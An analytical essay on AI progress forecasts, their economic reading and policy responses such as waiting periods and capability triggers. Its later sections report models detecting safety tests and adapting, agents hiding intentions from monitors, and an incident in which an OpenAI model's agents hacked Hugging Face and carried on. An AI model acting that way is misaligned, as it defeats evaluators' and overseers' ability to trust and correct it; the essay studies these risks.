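The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A forecast that assumed it would keep doubling every seven months would have put it at about seven hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That equals a doubling every 4.2 months since March 2025, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

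Some forecasts were too high. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress sped up, but by much less than that. METR's estimate for the leading model did not pass eight hours until February 2026.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revises a forecast upward, possibly by too much. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the prediction to over 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original prediction, but the year was not over, and Cotra's predictions referred to METR's older type of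 task. The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold annual growth, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

### How much the trend can tell us

Critics have questioned both METR's measurements and their relevance to ordinary work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months, while an error in the future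 doubling time could shift it by years.

The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in the length of tasks AI can complete may have been easier to achieve than future growth will be.

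The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times those the companies reported. If Naam is right, a forecaster could predict METR's measurements perfectly and still greatly overestimate what AI does at work.

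### The AI 2027 authors change their minds

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes far more capable than people, all during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. They had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. In a separate survey, forecasters had underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

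At that point both authors expected AI to take over coding later than in the scenario. They then moved their forecasts earlier. The table gives the date by which each author thought each milestone was as likely as not to have been reached. The first milestone is when an AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, more demanding milestone is when it would make the same choice about its researchers.

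| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Software engineers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Software engineers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) mainly cited faster growth in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace engineers. It added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

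The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (matching 2^0.8). In their most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of that size by November was below 4%.

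At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would have been much less surprising. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the uncertainty about AI therefore comes from companies keeping information secret, rather than from chance or complexity.

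### A sudden break in pretraining loss

Forecasters also disagree about which measure of progress to extend into the future. One such measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Someone extending the old trend over the next nine months would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 instead of about 0.12.

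The break could have come from human research rather than from AI improving itself. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of human research all at once. If so, the fast decline may not last. Two broader indices of AI capability showed no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on an answer.

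Loss also doesn't measure what models learn in later training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the improvement.

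### Growth, productivity and jobs

Economists disagree about how much the AI boom has already affected the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the United States without the surge in data-centre investment that began in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending amounted to 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which added nothing to US output. Furman estimates that the investment raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices.

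By contrast, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could account for about a third of growth. If the economy grew by 2% a year from mid-2024, or about 4.6% in total, Furman's 0.6% would be about an eighth of that growth, while the full 1.3%, with imports included, would be 29%. The treatment of imports could explain most of the gap, although the two estimates may also cover different periods.

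Forecasts of productivity growth vary even more. According to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman expected in July 2026 that US labour productivity would grow about 2.5% a year, up from about 1.5%, and rejected the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, growth of 2.5% a year would raise output per hour by 28%, while 10% a year would raise it by 159%. Productivity had grown 2.1% a year since late 2019, but Furman credited AI with only about half a percentage point in total over that period. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that productivity growth had slowed in 2026 and that he saw no "AI miracle" in the data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found only small effects so far and concluded that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

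These figures are evidence against forecasts of an immediate boom, but they are a poor guide to the next decade. Furman said some companies were hiring people to experiment with AI before the work produced any results, which lowers productivity at first. Weak early figures could therefore precede either a boom or a disappointment.

Predictions about jobs have ranged widely too. CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* cites estimates that AI could do 5% of jobs, that it could automate up to 30% of American working hours by 2030, and that 32% of European workers risk being replaced. These estimates measure different things, and none is a forecast of how many people will be unemployed in a given year. Carollo and colleagues find that the effects on American employment have so far been small and mixed, with some impact on workers early in their careers.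 In Furman's simulation, the extra spending from the AI boom has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

The best-known premature prediction about AI concerned radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI can now read many scans, but Mihov says hospitals need more radiologists than before because the software lets them handle far more images. Hinton's forecast was about AI's ability, and the mistake was to assume that demand for radiologists would fall as a result.

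### Forecasts with two peaks

The median is a poor summary when experts fall into two camps. Suppose half expect AI to automate most office work around 2028 and half around 2044, and each camp's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The median is 2036, but that would be a poor date for a company to plan around. The combined forecast gives only about a 2% chance that the automation will happen within two years of 2036, compared with 25% for within two years of 2028.

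The median can also hide a minority view. If 60 of 100 economists expect productivity to grow by 2.5% a year and 40 expect 10%, the median is 2.5%, just as it would be if all of them agreed. If 11 of the 60 switched to 10%, the median would jump to 10%. The average, 5.5%, reflects both groups' forecasts, but neither group expects growth at that rate.

Feedback between AI and AI research is one reason opinion might split like this. Suppose AI's abilities take a year to double. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the formula reaches infinity after 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so in practice progress would be explosive until something stopped it. If each doubling takes 20% longer, only three are complete after five years. So people who agree about today's AI can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree slightly about the next few years. Davidson (2026), in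 *Updates from METR report*, took METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

Reactions to the assessment were far apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months, while many others remained sceptical. But prominent people with strong views are not a representative sample. To find out whether opinion really clusters around two opposing views, researchers would have to survey a broad group and publish all the answers, not just the median. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will track experts' predictions of AI progress over time, which could provide such data.

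### How much has reached ordinary economic forecasts

Little of this disagreement appears in Furman's simulations. Data-centre spending raises GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if it levels off, and by about 0.7% if it keeps growing. If the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth is about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That is about the size of the IMF's usual error in forecasting world growth, and errors for a single country tend to be larger, so an AI slump of this size would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary forecasting error.

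The range is narrow partly because the model's equations come from decades of past data, and the people in it base their expectations on past patterns, not on what AI might soon be able to do. The model therefore can't show what would happen if AI automated most office work, and Furman stresses that it is only one model. Uncertainty about AI could be large even while standard forecasts look much as they did before.

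AI has already affected two figures that economists forecast, inflation and growth. Carollo and colleagues found that higher prices for memory chips, software and other AI-related goods raised overall US inflation. Growth now also depends more on share prices, which account for about half of the 0.6% in Furman's estimate. Seven companies produced about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. On 23 July 2026, the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in value, according to Feng. Hardly anyone can predict share prices, so growth forecasts become less certain as spending depends more on them.

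## Governing advanced AI when forecasts are unreliable

Governments are writing rules for advanced AI while experts' estimates of when it will arrive differ by years. If a forecast is wrong, governments may regulate too late or restrict something harmless. A forecast may also change what laboratories, investors and governments do, and so help to bring about or prevent the event it describes. More accurate methods would reduce errors but might increase forecasts' influence on behavior, because people act more readily on forecasts they trust.

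### Races and warnings

A laboratory that expects a rival to build powerful AI soon has a reason to spend more and test less. Suppose it plans nine months of safety tests because it believes its nearest rival is a year behind. A new forecast then puts the rival only four months behind. The laboratory now expects to lose its lead if it finishes the tests, so it cuts them to four months. The rival reads the same forecast and speeds up too. The forecast could come true even if no evidence supported it at first.

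The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In the late 1950s, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, they had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The United States had already begun a large missile programme and kept expanding it after the supposed Soviet lead had disappeared, so the forecast was probably only one cause of the buildup.

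People in the AI industry describe a similar effect. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up advanced AI, despite having spent years warning about it. Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the technology and helped the laboratory DeepMind get funding. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says its founders wanted to show the industry that careful development is possible. A leading company can do this more effectively, but Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". These are participants' opinions, and companies would compete for customers even if nobody had forecast superintelligence, so it is unclear how much the forecasts speed up development.

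The opposite argument is that warnings prompt precautions, and events in 2026 provide some evidence for it. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

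Forecasts may not fully explain this. An OpenAI model had recently hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, quoted in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and carried on. Such an incident would worry people whatever they thought about the future. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, is more clearly a precaution based on expectations. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that he may extend it if progress on safety is too slow.

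Warnings have led to statements much faster than to binding limits. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first call there were no new laws and no real enforcement (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Some officials also doubted the warnings. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said the fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

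Investors' reactions are also hard to interpret. Technology shares fell after the September statements, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced its delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors may have expected new rules to favour large companies, or other news that morning may have mattered more.

A forecast can hasten or delay the event it predicts, which can make it impossible to grade afterwards. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 40 months if nobody published a forecast, but someone publishes a forecast of 30 months. If the forecast sets off a race that brings the date forward by 5 months, AI arrives in 35 months and the forecaster looks nearly right. If it prompts precautions that push the date back by 5 months, AI arrives in 45 months and the forecaster looks badly wrong, despite knowing equally little in both cases.

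### Acting early on a forecast

Governments can respond to all this in at least four ways, which differ in how much they need to know about the future.

| Response | What someone has to forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act early on forecasts | Whether a danger is coming and roughly when, often years ahead | The precautions may prove needless |
| Set rules that measured capabilities trigger | How far capabilities will grow between the measurement and the response | Developers can aim at the measurement |
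| Build general resilience | Which kinds of harm are plausible, but not when | Society may not recover from some harms |
| Slow development down | Whether people will use the extra time well | Rivals abroad may not slow down |

Acting early depends most on forecasts. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a researcher at the project, says he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

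A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the harm × loss that the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Unreliable forecasts are a much bigger problem for expensive precautions than for cheap ones. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 2%. A forecaster who says 1% and another who says 10% will disagree about whether to take it. If the same precaution costs $50 million, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and both should support it.

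Most precautions against unlikely dangers will look like a waste afterwards. If each danger has a 10% chance of occurring, about nine in ten precautions will prove needless, even though each was a sensible decision. Needless precautions can also do harm. In 1976 the US government expected a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and there was about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. After an episode like this, officials may find it harder to persuade people to take precautions the next time.

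Delaying advanced AI needlessly could do great harm. Suppose the technology would prevent a million deaths a year, and a government holds it back from 2028 to 2040 because of a danger that never existed. About 12 million people would die who could have lived. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a delay of that length would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. Lifland would say it lowers the risk by far more than that, while an optimist would say there is hardly any risk to lower. No forecasting record can settle this disagreement, because there is no series of similar cases to learn from.

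### Waiting for a measured trigger

A government can avoid arguing about dates by deciding in advance what will happen when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, want laboratories to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen. People who expect the threshold in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can agree to the same rule, since it will impose no burden on the second group for years if they are right.

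Such rules still depend on a short forecast, because testing a model and enforcing a decision take time. If the two together take six months and METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by the time the rule takes effect the newest models will be handling tasks about 3.2 times as long as when testing began, or 1.8 times as long at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. The trigger has to be that far below the dangerous level, which nobody knows. Lifland thinks disputes over blocking a model are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too weak, but still wants the government to have the power to block models.

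A rule may also depend on an unstated forecast. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block only models that threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Applying these precise thresholds would require a forecast, because nobody can count the deaths that an unreleased model will cause. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and sees Anthropic's commercial interests behind it. Amodei's November proposals go further and would let the government block any model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

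Incident-reporting laws don't depend on forecasts. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). At the current doubling time, time horizons grow by about 10% in 15 days and 2% in 72 hours, so either deadline is short enough for regulators to learn from one model before the next is much more capable. Neither deadline would help stop an attack that lasts an hour. The reports could be most valuable as data, since forecasters have no reliable count of how often AI systems cause serious incidents.

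### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should not depend on estimates of when AI will become dangerous. They recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and help society recover from it however AI develops. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the main defences in email systems and browsers, where they also stop fraud by people without AI.

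Encryption shows the appeal and the limits of relying on resilience rather than forecasts. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to VandeHei and Allen, but cryptographers set up an emergency group to review it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency also urged immediate upgrades to encryption. An organisation that can replace its encryption quickly is safer whether the next attack comes from an AI model or a mathematician, and it doesn't need to know when the attack will come. However, the new standards that the models found a way to attack were themselves a resilience measure, and their designers had prepared for other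 kinds of attack.

The most serious objection to resilience is that it works only for harms that people can recover from. A bank can repay fraud victims, but no one can undo a lethal pandemic or an AI system's seizure of power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such sudden catastrophes unlikely, partly because they expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully. So their preference for resilience over control also depends on a forecast, though a much less precise one than a date for superintelligence. A government that can't afford every defence also has to forecast which ones it will need.

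Better information is one form of resilience that might also improve forecasts. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes one future in which anyone can get forecasts as good as a superforecaster's and trace a claim to its source, and another in which technology changes so fast, and so much material is false, that even the best tools cannot keep up. Forethought expects early differences to grow, because people with good tools are better at recognising which new tools to trust and because models are trained on text that earlier models generated. Institutions have corrected such problems before, but at human speed. The argument is plausible in both directions and rests on reasoning and historical analogy, so it supports investing in these tools early but does not show which future is more likely.

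### Slowing down so that observation can keep up

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait is meant to give evaluators time with each model before it speeds up research, so the law would not have to specify when AI will become dangerous.

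Any estimate of how much time this gains is itself a forecast. The table combines Lifland's estimates, in the two middle columns, with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
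| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each successive model. Researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the total delay. By contrast, the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since other research at the company continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

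All these numbers come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. But its developers favour slowing down and had no obvious reason to make the delays look small. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that this wait would not provide that much time. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a needless delay of 126 days would mean about 345,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. That is far fewer than with a delay to 2040, but it would also leave far less time to prepare.

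The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would grow about 32-fold in that time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained in June that political institutions move much more slowly than AI.

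Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but companies that build small custom models can't. A $5 million audit would take half the annual revenue of a company that brings in $10 million, and 0.01% of the revenue of one that brings in $50 billion. This is a good argument for exempting small companies, as New York does for those with revenue below $500 million. The argument is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to much more capable frontier models. The fact that a company would benefit from a rule also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. VandeHei and Allen note that small models carry risks too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

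Competition from China is a harder problem. Amodei puts the lead of US companies at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a longer American slowdown could end it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. That would preserve some of the lead, but nobody has tested how much. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

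The case for preparing to slow AI development is stronger than the case for slowing it now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that nobody knows what the future will bring, but that in many possible futures companies and governments will need to control the pace of development, and it will be too late to build the means then. Preparing is much less disruptive than pausing, but it may still give companies that expect a pause next year a reason to train as much as possible this year.

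### Tests that change what they measure

Three of the four responses depend on measuring what AI systems can do or how they behave, and people and models react to measurements as they do to forecasts. A law that sets a limit of 60 on a test gives developers a reason to produce models that score 59. They could do this by making a model weaker or by training it to fail a few questions that don't matter to its users. If the law instead requires a high score on a safety test, they can train models for that test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting the goal once people optimise for it.

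*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on standard safety tests. Other experiments it reviews found that monitoring works less well when agents know about it, and that penalising models for bad intentions in their written reasoning can teach them to hide those intentions.

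Car makers have deliberately designed cars to behave differently during tests. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

AI models can come to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

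A safety test is a forecast of later behaviour, and such suspicions could make it far too optimistic. In the worst case a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use:

misbehaviour in tests = (1 − share of tests suspected) × misbehaviour in real use

If the model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests, and always behaves well when it does, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of cases, one twenty-fifth of the real rate. The real gap is probably smaller, because the model may suspect a test without being sure, and the 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed its behaviour. A model that also suspects tests during ordinary work might behave just as well there. To correct the forecast, evaluators would need to know how often models suspect a test in real use and how much that suspicion changes their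 behaviour.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by using realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. OpenAI also monitors models while its own staff use them and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Regulators could publish a rule but keep the test questions secret and change them often, which would make it harder to train models to pass them. Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports this. These evaluators could compare a model's test results with its behaviour in the company's daily work, but they would still miss anything the model does only after release.

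### What finance can lend to AI policy

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It also resembles a trading halt, since both interrupt a feedback loop for a fixed time so that people can catch up. Exchanges decide in advance what triggers a halt, so nobody has to make a difficult decision during a crisis. A law on frontier AI could likewise specify that a serious security breach automatically pauses a company's use of AI agents in its own research until outside evaluators have examined the cause.

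Market halts have advantages that AI policy lacks. Everybody can see the S&P 500 fall by 7%, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous AI has become. Prices usually recover from a flash crash within minutes, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the damage it does may be permanent. Halting one company could also shift the work to others, much as the New York Stock Exchange's pauses in 2010 shifted orders to other venues. The US government could apply a halt to every company in the country, but not to those in China.

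Financial supervisors watch the market as a whole as well as individual firms. This part of the analogy fits AI agents better, because testing models one at a time will miss behaviour that arises only when they interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* examines this kind of behaviour. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents with similar training could react in unison and cause a "market meltdown" (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She suggested that this risk might require new rules.

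Supervisors could test for this before it happens by giving agents from many firms the same invented crisis and adding up their orders. The result would depend on whether the agents recognised the crisis as a test. Monitoring would be harder to organise outside finance because, unlike trades on an exchange, an AI agent's emails, software and purchases may be spread over dozens of platforms that share no records. Combining those records would reveal a great deal about the people the agents work for, so a monitoring system would need strict limits on who could see individual actions.
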